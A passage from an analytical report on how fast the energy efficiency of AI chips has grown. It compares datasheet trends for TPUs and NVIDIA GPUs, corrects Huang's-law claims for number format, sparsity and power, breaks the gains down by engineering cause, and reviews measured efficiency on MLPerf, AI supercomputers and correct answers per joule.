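The last figure counts FP8 operations, so it is not comparable with the others. Ironwood is the first of these TPUs that runs FP8 faster than BF16, at 4,614 TFLOP/s compared with 2,307. In BF16, its performance per watt is half as high, about 14.7 times that of TPU v2. Counting FP8 instead of BF16 operations for Ironwood shortens the calculated doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.6.

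The BF16 gain averaged 40% a year, the same as Rahman's estimate, but it was uneven. Performance per watt rose by only 6% in the two years between TPU v4 and TPU v5p, then by a factor of 2.8 in the next two. The doubling time calculated from the first chip and the latest one available was 1.7 years in 2021, 2.5 years in 2023 and 2.1 years in 2025. The series leaves out Trillium, a 2024 TPU that Google designed mainly for running models after training. With five points and such large jumps, the data are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

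### Why the estimates disagree

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their growth rates are higher than Epoch AI's. One is the choice of chips. Epoch AI includes desktop graphics cards, chips from many companies, and specialised designs, and weights them all equally in its trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this gives too much influence to chips few people use, and that NVIDIA's datacentre range shows the progress most firms using AI experience. Epoch AI has a broader purpose, and even includes chips with no record of training a notable model if manufacturers clearly designed them for machine learning. A forecast for AI hardware as a whole needs some of this breadth, since NVIDIA may not keep its share of the market.

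The other reason is that Epoch AI lists ordinary and tensor-core FP16 as separate series, while the MIT group joins them into one. NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, is rated at 21 TFLOP/s in FP16. Its successor, the V100 of 2017, is rated at 31 TFLOP/s on its ordinary circuits and 125 on its tensor cores. From one chip to the next, a separate series for ordinary FP16 rises by a factor of 1.5, while the joined series rises by a factor of 6.

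The MIT group combines the series for ordinary circuits and tensor cores because the two compete for space on the same chip. NVIDIA can remove ordinary circuits to make room for tensor cores, as it appears to have done with most of the FP64 circuits in the B300. Tracking only ordinary circuits would then show slow progress or even decline, although the chip has become much better at the work its buyers want. Epoch AI's separate series are more useful for measuring how fast chips improve when the type of operation stays the same.

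Some of the growth in the MIT data came from changes in the type of operation. Performance per watt rose about 1,000-fold in 18 years, from 0.002 TFLOP per joule for the C870 in 2007 to 2.05 for the B300. The switch from FP32 to FP16 contributed a factor of 2, judging by the P100, which runs FP16 twice as fast as FP32. The switch to tensor cores contributed another factor of 4, judging by the V100. Dividing out both factors leaves a gain of about 125-fold, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Treating the two switches the same way in both analyses therefore removes most of the disagreement with Epoch AI, even with the sample limited to NVIDIA.

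A 1,000-fold gain in 18 years is a doubling every 1.8 years, but the fitted line gives a doubling every 1.57 years. The line is steeper because the two switches happened close together near the middle of the record, with low values before them and high values after. A straight line through such data tends to run too low just after the jump and too high at the end. A line fitted to the datasheet values of the 18 chips reaches nearly 5 TFLOP per joule in 2025, more than twice the B300's rating. As with Koomey's law, the fit can still explain almost all of the variation because the total increase is so large.

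The growth rate also depends on whether the ratings assume sparsity. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Sparse ratings, which assume this skipping, raise only the later part of the series, so they make the trend steeper. For all 102 chips, using them raises growth in FP16 performance per watt from about 55% a year to 65%. Del Sozzo and colleagues report both versions and note that many programs can't use the feature.

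The joined series better describes what a buyer of NVIDIA's best chips has gained since 2007. It is less suitable for a forecast, because AI developers can't switch from FP32 to FP16 a second time. Another change of similar size may come, but a forecaster should have a particular one in mind before assuming it will. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at the rates they measured, because they expect diminishing returns from several of the improvements.

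### Huang's law

The fastest published rates come from Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about chip history, traces it to a 2018 speech in which Huang spoke of "a new law". He said that NVIDIA's GPUs had made certain molecular simulations 25 times faster in five years, compared with ten times from Moore's law. Tekla Perry of IEEE Spectrum gave the law its name. In 2020, Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal reported a 317-fold gain in an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020, or a doubling about every 11 months.

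In 2024, Huang presented a larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing in eight years, by comparing the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 TFLOP/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is growth of 138% a year. They object that the figure relies on only five GPUs and mixes formats, since the first speed is for FP16 and the last is for sparse FP4. The figure also measures speed without accounting for the extra power that newer chips use.

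Correcting for sparsity halves the gain. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a tensor core's speed, so comparing both chips at FP16 removes another factor of 4 and leaves a gain of about 130 times.

The last correction is for power. Huang's 19 TFLOP/s matches the plug-in version of the P100, which is rated at 250 watts. The B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, so dividing the remaining performance gain by 4 leaves about a 33-fold gain in performance per watt.

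| | Gain from 2016 to 2024 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's comparison | 1,050 | 0.8 years |
| Without sparsity | 530 | 0.9 years |
| FP16 for both chips | 130 | 1.1 years |
| Per watt | 33 | 1.6 years |

Even this gain is slightly too high. A speed of 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4 implies 2,500 in dense FP16, but the 1,000-watt B200 achieves 2,250. Epoch AI lists 2,500 for the version in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, so Huang's figure appears to be for that version. With 2,250, the final gain is about 30-fold, and the doubling time still rounds to 1.6 years.

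This is close to the MIT study's 1.57 years, but it is not independent support, because that study's sample includes both the P100 and the B200. The gain also includes a factor of 4 from tensor cores, which arrived in 2017. Without that factor, performance per watt grew between 7- and 8-fold, doubling about every 2.8 years.

The other gains were still real, since a developer whose model works well in FP4 gets four times as many operations from the same tensor cores. But such gains are limited, because two more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit. Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech made a similar objection in 2020, when he argued that manufacturers had been using up the easy improvements. He also pointed out that NVIDIA's figures covered just eight years and suggested waiting until 2030 before calling the trend a law. The Chip Letter accepts that the easy changes of format will not repeat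 and proposes a weaker version of the law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law at first but the rate falls over time. This version fits the corrected figures better, but it is of little use for forecasting because it doesn't state how fast the rate will fall.

### The newest chips

The MIT series ends in 2025, and NVIDIA has since introduced Rubin. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduces NVIDIA's specifications, which rate each Rubin GPU at 4,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 17,500 in FP8.

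Rubin's power draw is less certain. NVIDIA (2026) treats the whole data centre as the unit of computing, and the available figures for a single GPU come from weaker sources. *NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a blog post by a company that rents out GPUs, mentions unofficial reports of 2,300 watts, up from an earlier 1,800. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* instead lists 1,800 watts as the setting for maximum efficiency and 2,300 as the setting for maximum performance.

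| NVIDIA GPU | Year | Dense FP16, TFLOP/s | Rated power, watts | TFLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 1,100 | 2.05 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 1,800–2,300 (unofficial) | 1.7–2.2 |

In dense FP16, performance per watt doubled about every 2.9 years from the V100 to the B200 and has not risen since. The B300 is about 9% less efficient than the B200 because it has the same speed and a higher power rating, although Epoch AI lists it at 2,500 TFLOP/s, which would make the two about equally efficient. Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 at either of its reported power levels. The plug-in version of the H100, from 2022, already achieved about 2.2 TFLOP per joule by its specifications.

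AMD's MI355X, also from 2025, gives a similar result. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate it at 1.12 times the B300's FP16 speed and 1.27 times its power, or about 1.8 TFLOP per joule. AMD has caught up with NVIDIA in speed since 2017, when NVIDIA's best GPU was five times as fast as AMD's in FP16, but the MI355X does not show that AMD kept improving efficiency while NVIDIA stalled. Google's Ironwood did better, with a 2.8-fold gain in BF16 over TPU v5p, though part of that gain made up for the lack of progress in the previous generation.

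FP16 has stalled partly because NVIDIA now designs its chips to favor shorter number formats. The MIT group left FP8 and FP4 out of its trends because a tensor core usually doubles its speed each time the number of bits halves, so the FP16 trend would apply to the shorter formats too. On recent chips, however, speed has more than doubled at some of these steps. The B300 runs dense FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8, and Rubin runs FP8 about 4.4 times as fast as FP16. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 35,000 TFLOP/s for FP4 training, nearly 9 times its FP16 speed.

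How Rubin compares with the published trends therefore depends on the format. The next table projects the H100's performance per watt four years forward at the annual growth rates from Epoch AI's 2023 study (26%), Rahman (40%) and the MIT group (55%).

| TFLOP per joule, dense | H100, 2022 | 2026 at 26% a year | 2026 at 40% a year | 2026 at 55% a year | Rubin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 1.7–2.2 |
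| FP8 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 7.6–9.7 |

Rubin is well below even the slowest projection in FP16 and between the two slower ones in FP8. Comparing the H100 in FP8 with Rubin in FP4 would bring the result closer to the fastest projection, but that would again count a change of format as growth.

Rubin does keep up with the trend in memory bandwidth per watt. Its bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second is 9.6 to 12.2 gigabytes a second per watt, up from 4.7 for the H100. That is growth of 19% to 27% a year, at or above the 19.4% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the years up to 2025.

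## Which engineering changes produced the gains

Some of the engineering changes behind these trends, such as finer manufacturing, can happen again with every generation of chips, but others, such as the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, can happen only once. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the past growth came from each kind of change.

### NVIDIA's accounting

The best-known breakdown comes from William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X, a 2012 GPU that performs 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion by its most favourable rating. It divides this gain among four causes. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion operations a second, and adds a fifth cause, the combination of two dies (pieces of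 silicon) in one GPU.

| Source of the gain in speed | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Gain in rated speed | 1,015 | 5,076 |

Multiplying the factors together gives totals close to the actual gains, but this doesn't confirm the individual factors. The Next Platform, a news site about high-performance computing, splits the same 1,000-fold gain differently, into factors of 4 for shorter number formats, 2.5 for manufacturing and 100 for everything else.

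The figures also come from the manufacturer, and they compare full 32-bit operations on the oldest chip with sparse 8-bit or 4-bit operations on the newest. Dally's slides list the H100 at 9 trillion operations per joule, but 4,000 trillion operations per second at 700 watts is only 5.7 trillion per joule.

All the factors in the table are for speed. For energy efficiency, Dally gives a 1,250-fold gain over 12 years, which implies that the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. The efficiency gain amounts to a doubling every 1.2 years, faster than any trend researchers have fitted to datasheets, because it includes gains from sparsity and every change of number format.

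The factors don't fully explain this gain either. A second die adds speed and power together, so it shouldn't change performance per watt much. The other four factors multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain Dally states, so at least one of them must have raised speed more than efficiency.

### Why shorter numbers save energy

A circuit multiplies two numbers much as people do long multiplication, combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adding up the results. Multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 1,024 of these combinations, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 64. Dally said that the energy for a multiplication is proportional to the square of the number of bits, according to StatNano (2023), which reprints an IEEE Spectrum report on his talk. Going from 32 bits to 8 would therefore cut the energy by a factor of 16, the same factor he gave for number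 formats.

Horowitz's 2014 paper, *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, provides energy figures for checking this, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Dally reproduces them. They are for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process that is now several generations old, so the ratios are more useful today than the absolute values.

| Operation, 45-nanometre process | Energy (picojoules) |
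|---|---|
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM | 640 |

The energy needed to multiply two integers grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 32-bit multiplication takes 15.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one. The saving is smaller for floating-point numbers because some of the bits store an exponent, which the circuit adds rather than multiplies. A multiplication and an addition together take 4.6 picojoules in FP32 and 1.5 in FP16, a factor of 3.1. The energy needed to read memory falls only in proportion to the number of bits. Halving the bits therefore cuts energy use by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on how much of a chip's energy goes into multiplication.

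NVIDIA's speed ratings are mostly at the low end of this range. The B200 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, which explains why Dally's factor for formats rose only from 16 to 32 when he included FP4. If each of the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 had only doubled performance, formats would account for a factor of 8, and more of the total gain would have to come from the other causes.

This choice affects the estimate of how fast chips improve at a fixed format. If formats contributed a factor of 32, dividing the 1,250-fold efficiency gain by the contributions of formats and sparsity leaves about a 20-fold gain, or a doubling every 2.8 years. If formats contributed a factor of 8, the remaining gain is 78-fold, or a doubling every 1.9 years.

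### Doing more work with each instruction

Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it, and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that this overhead uses about 30 picojoules per instruction on an NVIDIA GPU, based on energy figures for the 45-nanometre process. The overhead is about the same whether the instruction does two operations or a hundred.

NVIDIA's GPUs originally did one multiplication and one addition per instruction. The company later added an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and sums the results. In 2017, the V100 introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices. NVIDIA markets this matrix instruction as a tensor core.

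| Instruction (16-bit) | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Arithmetic and overhead (picojoules) | Total per operation (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 |
| Four-element product | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 4×4 matrix product | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 |

The energy per operation falls by a factor of 14, close to Dally's 12.5 for complex instructions. This makes the 12.5 the best supported of his large factors, although the energy figures are also his.

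The gain can't recur because little overhead is left to remove. By the same calculation, overhead takes 95% of the energy for the simplest instruction but only 21% for the matrix instruction. In a 2026 talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally put the overhead of current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would raise efficiency by at most about 12%.

Early accelerators gained much of their advantage by avoiding the large energy overhead of ordinary processors. Dally cites a measurement of 250 picojoules for an instruction on an ARM processor, although the 16-bit addition itself needs only about 0.03 picojoules.

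### Moving data

In Horowitz's figures, an FP16 multiplication and addition together take 1.5 picojoules, but reading the two 16-bit numbers from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, takes 640 picojoules. A chip that fetched its numbers from DRAM for every operation would use more than 99% of its energy on memory.

Designers avoid this by keeping data close to the arithmetic circuits and reusing them. Reading 32 bits takes about 5 picojoules from a local memory of a few kilobytes and 50 from an on-chip memory of several megabytes, according to Dally's slides. Matrix multiplication suits reuse well. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices involves two million numbers and a billion multiplications, so each number is used 1,000 times. If the chip reads each number from DRAM only once, those reads use 0.64 picojoules per multiplication, less than half the energy of the arithmetic.

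A language model that writes text for a single user offers much less reuse. It uses nearly all of its parameters about once each to produce each word or part of a word. Shorter formats still help, because a 4-bit parameter takes a quarter as much energy to read as a 16-bit one, but the saving grows in proportion to the bits removed, not their square. Serving many users together lets the chip use each parameter several times per read.

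Arithmetic and memory access both take less energy than they did in 2014. Estimates for more recent chips are roughly 0.15 picojoules for an FP16 operation and 5 picojoules for each bit read from DRAM, compared with about 0.75 and 20 in Horowitz's figures. Because the two have fallen by similar factors, about five and four, reading a 16-bit number from DRAM still takes several hundred times as much energy as performing an operation on it.

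### The accelerator wall

Dally's breakdown covers one company's chips for one kind of work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate the contributions of transistors and design more systematically. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast and efficient a chip should be, given its manufacturing process, size, clock frequency and power. They then divided the actual improvement between two chips by the improvement the model predicted:

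specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from better or more numerous transistors

A specialisation return of 1 means the newer design makes no better use of its transistors than the older one. For chips that mine Bitcoin, performance per unit of area rose 510-fold in a few years, but transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so the specialisation return was only 1.7. In five benchmarks based on three computer games, run on GPUs from 2011 to 2017, frames per joule rose between 4.7- and 7.5-fold, and the specialisation return was between 1.0 and 1.5.

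Fuchs and Wentzlaff got a different result for neural networks. In published designs for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, they found specialisation returns of up to 6. Energy efficiency improved 14-fold for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and 7-fold for VGG-16, a larger one. Even so, the fastest designs were faster mainly because they used more hardware.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that specialisation would reach a limit they called the accelerator wall. A fixed problem has a finite number of good designs, and engineers can't gain from the same improvement twice. In a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today, they called the gains from specialisation "non-recurring". Paradoxically, they noted, the problems best suited to specialised chips are also those where engineers soon find nearly the best design, because these problems are stable and well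 understood.

"The Accelerator Wall" estimated how much further specialized chips could improve by plotting actual gains against the gains expected from transistors and extending the curve to a 5-nanometre process, then the last on the industry's roadmap. It projected further efficiency gains of 1.4 to 1.7 times for graphics and 2.7 to 3.5 times for neural networks on FPGAs.

Later AI chips allow a rough test of the projection. NVIDIA made the 2017 V100 with what Dally classifies as a 16-nanometre process, and the H100 with a 5-nanometre one. Dense FP16 performance per watt rose 3.4-fold from the V100 to the H100, which is within the projected range. But the projection started from FPGAs made with 20- and 28-nanometre processes, which had more to gain from better transistors. The GPUs matched it despite starting from a newer process, so they did somewhat better than expected.

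Other comparisons clearly exceed the range. With dense FP8, the H100's gain over the V100 is almost 7-fold. Google's TPUs improved 4.9-fold in 16-bit efficiency between 2017 and 2021. TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, has also moved beyond 5 nanometres and began producing 3-nanometre chips in late 2022.

The numerical limit for neural networks was therefore too low, or at least doesn't carry over from FPGAs to other chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had warned that this projection was less certain than the one for graphics because they had only four years of data. Their list of specialisation methods includes 8-bit arithmetic, but they could not tell from a curve fitted to past designs how much the industry would gain from it.

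Their argument about one-time gains has held up better. They found that Bitcoin miners gained most of their return from specialisation when they moved to a new type of chip, and little afterwards. Dally's factor for complex instructions also rose sharply when NVIDIA introduced matrix instructions, but did not increase between his 2023 and 2024 accounts. NVIDIA also started from an unusually low base, because it had designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing. Today's AI chips have less unsuitable hardware to replace.

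### How far number formats can shrink

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the rounding error depends on which values are chosen. If they are whole numbers, rounding 1.5 to 1 or 2 gives an error of 33%. Dally calculates that a 4-bit floating-point format reduces the worst error to 13%, and that a logarithmic format, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, reduces it to 9%. A logarithmic format makes multiplication easier, because the circuit only has to add exponents, but it makes addition harder.

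Another method gives each small group of numbers its own scale. If all the numbers in a group are tiny, the chip can spread the 16 values of a 4-bit format over that narrow range instead of leaving most of them unused. Dally describes groups of 16 to 64 numbers. An 8-bit scale shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit per number, so the format uses 4.5 bits per number. The chip can also clip the few largest values, which makes those less accurate but leaves finer steps for the rest.

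NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses these ideas. According to the published summary of Dally's 2026 talk, it is comparable in accuracy to 6-bit formats. NVIDIA also reports that companies including Cognition and Red Hat use NVFP4 in production and have seen faster responses and higher throughput. These reports are evidence that 4-bit inference (running a trained model) is practical for some products. Because they come from the seller and mostly concern speed, they are weak evidence that 4 bits are accurate enough for every model.

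Training is more demanding because it changes the parameters in many small steps, and a coarse format can round a small step to zero. Developers can keep the sensitive calculations in longer formats, but then they gain less than the rated speed suggests. Suppose 4-bit arithmetic uses half as much energy as 8-bit, and a developer can use it for 80% of the work. Total energy falls by 40%, so efficiency rises by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.

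Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that bit widths can keep shrinking as before. A 2-bit format would have only four values, and better scaling can make up for only part of the lost precision. It would probably also save less energy than earlier reductions did, because multiplication uses a smaller share of a chip's energy as the numbers get shorter.

Chips could exploit sparsity further. NVIDIA's chips skip two of every four values, and only among the parameters. According to StatNano, Dally wants to skip a larger share, and to skip zeros among the intermediate results too. The gain depends on the network, because the skipped values have to be close enough to zero for the model to work without them.

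### Manufacturing, packaging and memory

Better manufacturing is the most repeatable source of improvement in Dally's accounts, but a slow one. Gains of 2.5 times over ten years and 3 times over twelve both correspond to about 10% a year, or a doubling every 7.6 years. Manufacturing alone would have raised performance per watt far more slowly than any of the published trends.

Between the 28-nanometre process of 2012 and the 4-nanometre process of the B200, the spacing of a chip's metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, according to Dally's 2026 talk. He considers this spacing more important than the number in the process name, which fell by a factor of seven. When the voltage stays fixed, switching energy falls roughly in proportion to a transistor's dimensions, so one would expect about a threefold gain.

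Dally's manufacturing factor also rose only 20% in the latest step, from 2.5 for the H100 to 3 for the B200. The rest of the fivefold increase in rated speed came from FP4 and the second die.

Putting two dies in one package mainly increases speed. NVIDIA had already made each die about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, and it connected the B200's two dies with a link that carries 10 terabytes a second. A short link inside the package can use less energy than a connection between separate GPUs, but the second die still needs its own power.

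Changes to memory are more promising for efficiency. In 2016 NVIDIA began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips beside the processor, in its datacentre GPUs. The B200 can read 8 terabytes a second from this memory. At Horowitz's 20 picojoules per bit, that would take 1,280 watts, more than the whole GPU is rated for. At the more recent estimate of 5 picojoules, it would take 320 watts, about a third of the GPU's rating. Dally lists three-dimensional memory among his future directions, since placing memory closer to the arithmetic circuits would reduce this power use.

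An experimental NVIDIA chip combines several of these ideas. It uses a 5-nanometre process and 4-bit numbers, with a separate scale for each group of numbers, and achieves 95.6 trillion operations per joule when half of the input values are zero. That is 17 times the H100's rating in sparse FP8. But the chip measures only 0.15 square millimetres, and it reaches this efficiency at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its voltage range. Since switching energy is proportional to voltage squared, running it at 1.05 volts, the top of the range, would take about five times as much energy per operation. Most of the remaining advantage over the H100 could then come from the shorter format. Lowering the voltage also slows the clock, which ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, so running at the best efficiency would require many more circuits to do the same work in the same time.

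Continued progress thus depends on new ideas. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's own account of the 2023 talk, reports Dally's view that engineers must invent and test "fresh ingredients" for each new processor, whereas a generation ago they could rely mostly on smaller and faster transistors. One-time gains can still produce a fairly steady trend if they arrive often enough, as they did for AI chips between 2012 and 2024.

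In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but he gave no date. If engineers achieve this in ten years and manufacturing keeps contributing 10% a year, performance per watt will double about every 2.2 years. If it takes twenty years, the doubling time will be about 3.4 years.

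## Measured efficiency on benchmarks and in operating systems

Measuring efficiency, rather than calculating it from datasheets, requires measuring both the useful work a machine completes and the energy it uses. Few published figures are based on measurements of both. Researchers often know the running time but only the rated power, or the power but only the rated speed, and estimate the missing value.

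### Training benchmarks

MLPerf is a set of standard tasks for comparing AI computers. For the training tasks, companies report how long their machines take to train a given network to a specified level of quality. The reported time therefore includes delays caused by slow memory, networking or software.

*CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu et al., 2025) studies when data centres should replace their hardware, using MLPerf results for accelerators released between 2018 and 2024 by NVIDIA, Google, Intel and several other companies. For each task and release year, it selects the submission with the shortest running time per node (a server that usually holds several chips), then fits an exponential trend. Averaged over 18 tasks, energy efficiency doubled every 23 months, or grew by 43% a year. This is close to the 40% a year that Rahman estimated from datasheets, but the rate varies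 widely between tasks. The table shows half of them.

| Task | Type of network | MLPerf versions used | Months for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Image generation | 4.0–5.0 | 9 ± 2 |
| Llama 2 fine-tuning | Language | 4.0–5.0 | 10 ± 1 |
| GPT-3 | Language | 3.1–4.1 | 15 ± 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | Language | 5.0 | 18 ± 0 |
| BERT | Language | 0.7–5.0 | 21 ± 3 |
| Mask R-CNN | Object detection | 0.7–3.1 | 46 ± 17 |
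| NMT | Translation | 0.7 | 66 ± 12 |
| ResNet | Image recognition | 0.7–4.0 | 69 ± 16 |
| RetinaNet | Object detection | 2.1–5.0 | 102 ± 70 |

The average doubling time depends on how it is calculated. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues report 23 ± 16 months, where the ±16 reflects the differences between tasks. They averaged the growth rates and converted the result to months, which gives fast-improving tasks more influence than averaging the doubling times would. The simple average of the 18 doubling times is 38 months, and the median is 28 months.

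Some of the trends are based on very few submissions. The Llama 3.1 trend has a margin of ±0 only because it uses two submissions, and a line always passes exactly through two points. The NMT trend uses three, all from one early round of the benchmark. When Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues selected the most energy-efficient submissions instead of the fastest, one of those three changed, and the doubling time for NMT fell from 66 months to 25. The average over all tasks changed much less, from 23 months to 21.

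Software could explain much of the spread, because the same improvement in hardware can produce different measured gains on new and old tasks. When a task is new, engineers are still learning how to run it well, so later submissions gain from better code as well as better chips. Suppose a chip is twice as efficient as one released two years earlier, and better code adds a factor of 1.5. The measured efficiency triples, which means it doubles every 15 months, the same as for GPT-3. On an old task, engineers have already found most of the savings in software, and the network may be too small to keep a newer chip busy. If the same chip delivers only 1.3 times the efficiency of its predecessor on that task, the doubling time is 63 months, close to the 69 months for ResNet.

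The results fit this explanation fairly well. For seven of the training tasks, all the selected submissions come from version 3.1 of the benchmark or later, and their median doubling time is 18 months. For the seven tasks with submissions going back to version 0.7, the median is 65 months. BERT is an exception in the older group, with a doubling time of 21 months. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and NVIDIA designed the H100's 8-bit arithmetic with transformers in mind. The newer tasks may therefore also improve faster because recent chips suit them better. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues did not separate the effects of chips, software and number formats, so their 43% a year is not a growth rate for chips alone.

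The energy figures are also only partly measured. MLPerf has a category in which companies report the electricity their machines used, but Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues used the TDP when no measurement was available. A chip draws less than its TDP while it waits for data, so this substitution probably overstates the energy new chips need for small networks such as ResNet and understates the rate of progress on those tasks.

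Even between the same two chips, the efficiency gain depends on the task. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues calculated that a data centre in Virginia that replaced A100s with B200s could do 1.9 times as much work for the same carbon emissions when running BERT, and 20.5 times as much when fine-tuning Llama 2. These figures include the emissions from manufacturing the new hardware.

Speed also improved faster than efficiency, at an average of 74% a year compared with 43%, so power per node rose by about a fifth each year.

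### Whole AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers complete installations, including the processors, networking and cooling around the accelerators. It uses data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Performance per watt rose by 34% a year (90% confidence interval 25% to 43%), doubling every 2.4 years (1.9 to 3.1). This is close to the rate of the Green500 up to 2024.

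Each year over the same period, the speed of the leading AI systems grew 2.5-fold and their power requirement doubled. Most of the growth in speed therefore came from using more electricity.

The efficiency figures for these real systems are mostly calculated. Pilz and colleagues calculated each system's speed by multiplying its number of chips by the chips' advertised dense 16-bit speed. For power, they used the operator's stated peak requirement if there was one. Otherwise, they estimated the chips' power from their number and type, added a fixed share for other computing equipment, and then added the power for cooling and electrical conversion.

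Pilz and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to more efficient chips and less than 5% a year to cooling and electrical conversion. Efficiency in cooling and conversion is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. They assumed that the PUE of these systems followed the industry average, so the small contribution from cooling is partly an assumption. But it can't have been much larger, because PUE was already close to its minimum of 1. For systems with estimated power, they also assumed that other equipment used a fixed share, so they could not detect a separate improvement in processors or network switches.

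The contribution from chips is easier to verify, because efficiency rose noticeably whenever operators adopted a new generation. Adoption lagged behind release, however. The V100, released in 2017, provided more than 90% of the computing power in these systems from 2019 to 2021, and the H100, released in 2022, passed 50% by July 2024. A slowdown in new chips could therefore take around two years to affect the efficiency of large installations.

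Comparing the fastest systems at each end of the record gives a much lower growth rate than the fitted trend. Summit, a US government machine, was the fastest in January 2019, with 27,648 V100s and a power requirement of 13 megawatts, or 0.27 TFLOP per joule at peak speed. Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, was the fastest in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and an estimated 300 megawatts, or 0.67 TFLOP per joule. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 2.5 in six years, which is equivalent to doubling every 4.7 years. Two machines are a poor basis for a trend, and Summit may have been unusually efficient for its time. But the gap shows how much the fitted rate depends on the other systems, for some of which power use is estimated.

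In the Colossus estimate, more than half the power goes to equipment other than accelerators. The estimate comes to 1,500 watts per chip, while the H100 itself is rated at 700 watts.

Pilz and colleagues assume that a system delivers 40% of its peak speed when they calculate how large it must be for a training run. Failures and restarts cause further losses. Jouppi and colleagues report that when Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, training made 93% of the progress it would have made without interruptions. A similar measure was 97% for Gemini 1.0, which was trained on a smaller scale. If losses keep rising as systems grow, delivered efficiency will increase slightly more slowly than rated efficiency.

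### Correct answers per joule

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much energy AI models need to answer questions correctly, because users care more about answers than operations. The researchers gave over a million questions to more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation, and measured each accelerator's power draw every 50 milliseconds. The questions came from real ChatGPT conversations and from tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the conversations, an answer counted as correct if another AI model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer.

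They found that correct answers per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months, a doubling about every four months. They attribute a factor of 3.0 to better models and 5.9 to better accelerators. Both are much faster than the trends in chip ratings, but correct answers per joule is a different quantity from FLOP per joule. The relation between them is:

correct answers per joule = (share of answers correct × FLOP per joule) ÷ FLOP per question

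Only FLOP per joule describes the hardware. Correct answers per joule double on the same chip if a new model gets twice as many questions right with the same number of operations, or if it needs half as many operations for each answer.

The share of correct answers rose from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023 to 71.3% for the best of 2025. This is a factor of 3.1, almost exactly the gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to models. If they calculated that gain from accuracy alone, any savings from models that need fewer operations would be included in the factor of 5.9 they attribute to accelerators. Accuracy can't rise by another factor of 3.1 on the same questions, because going from 71.3% to 100% would add only a factor of 1.4.

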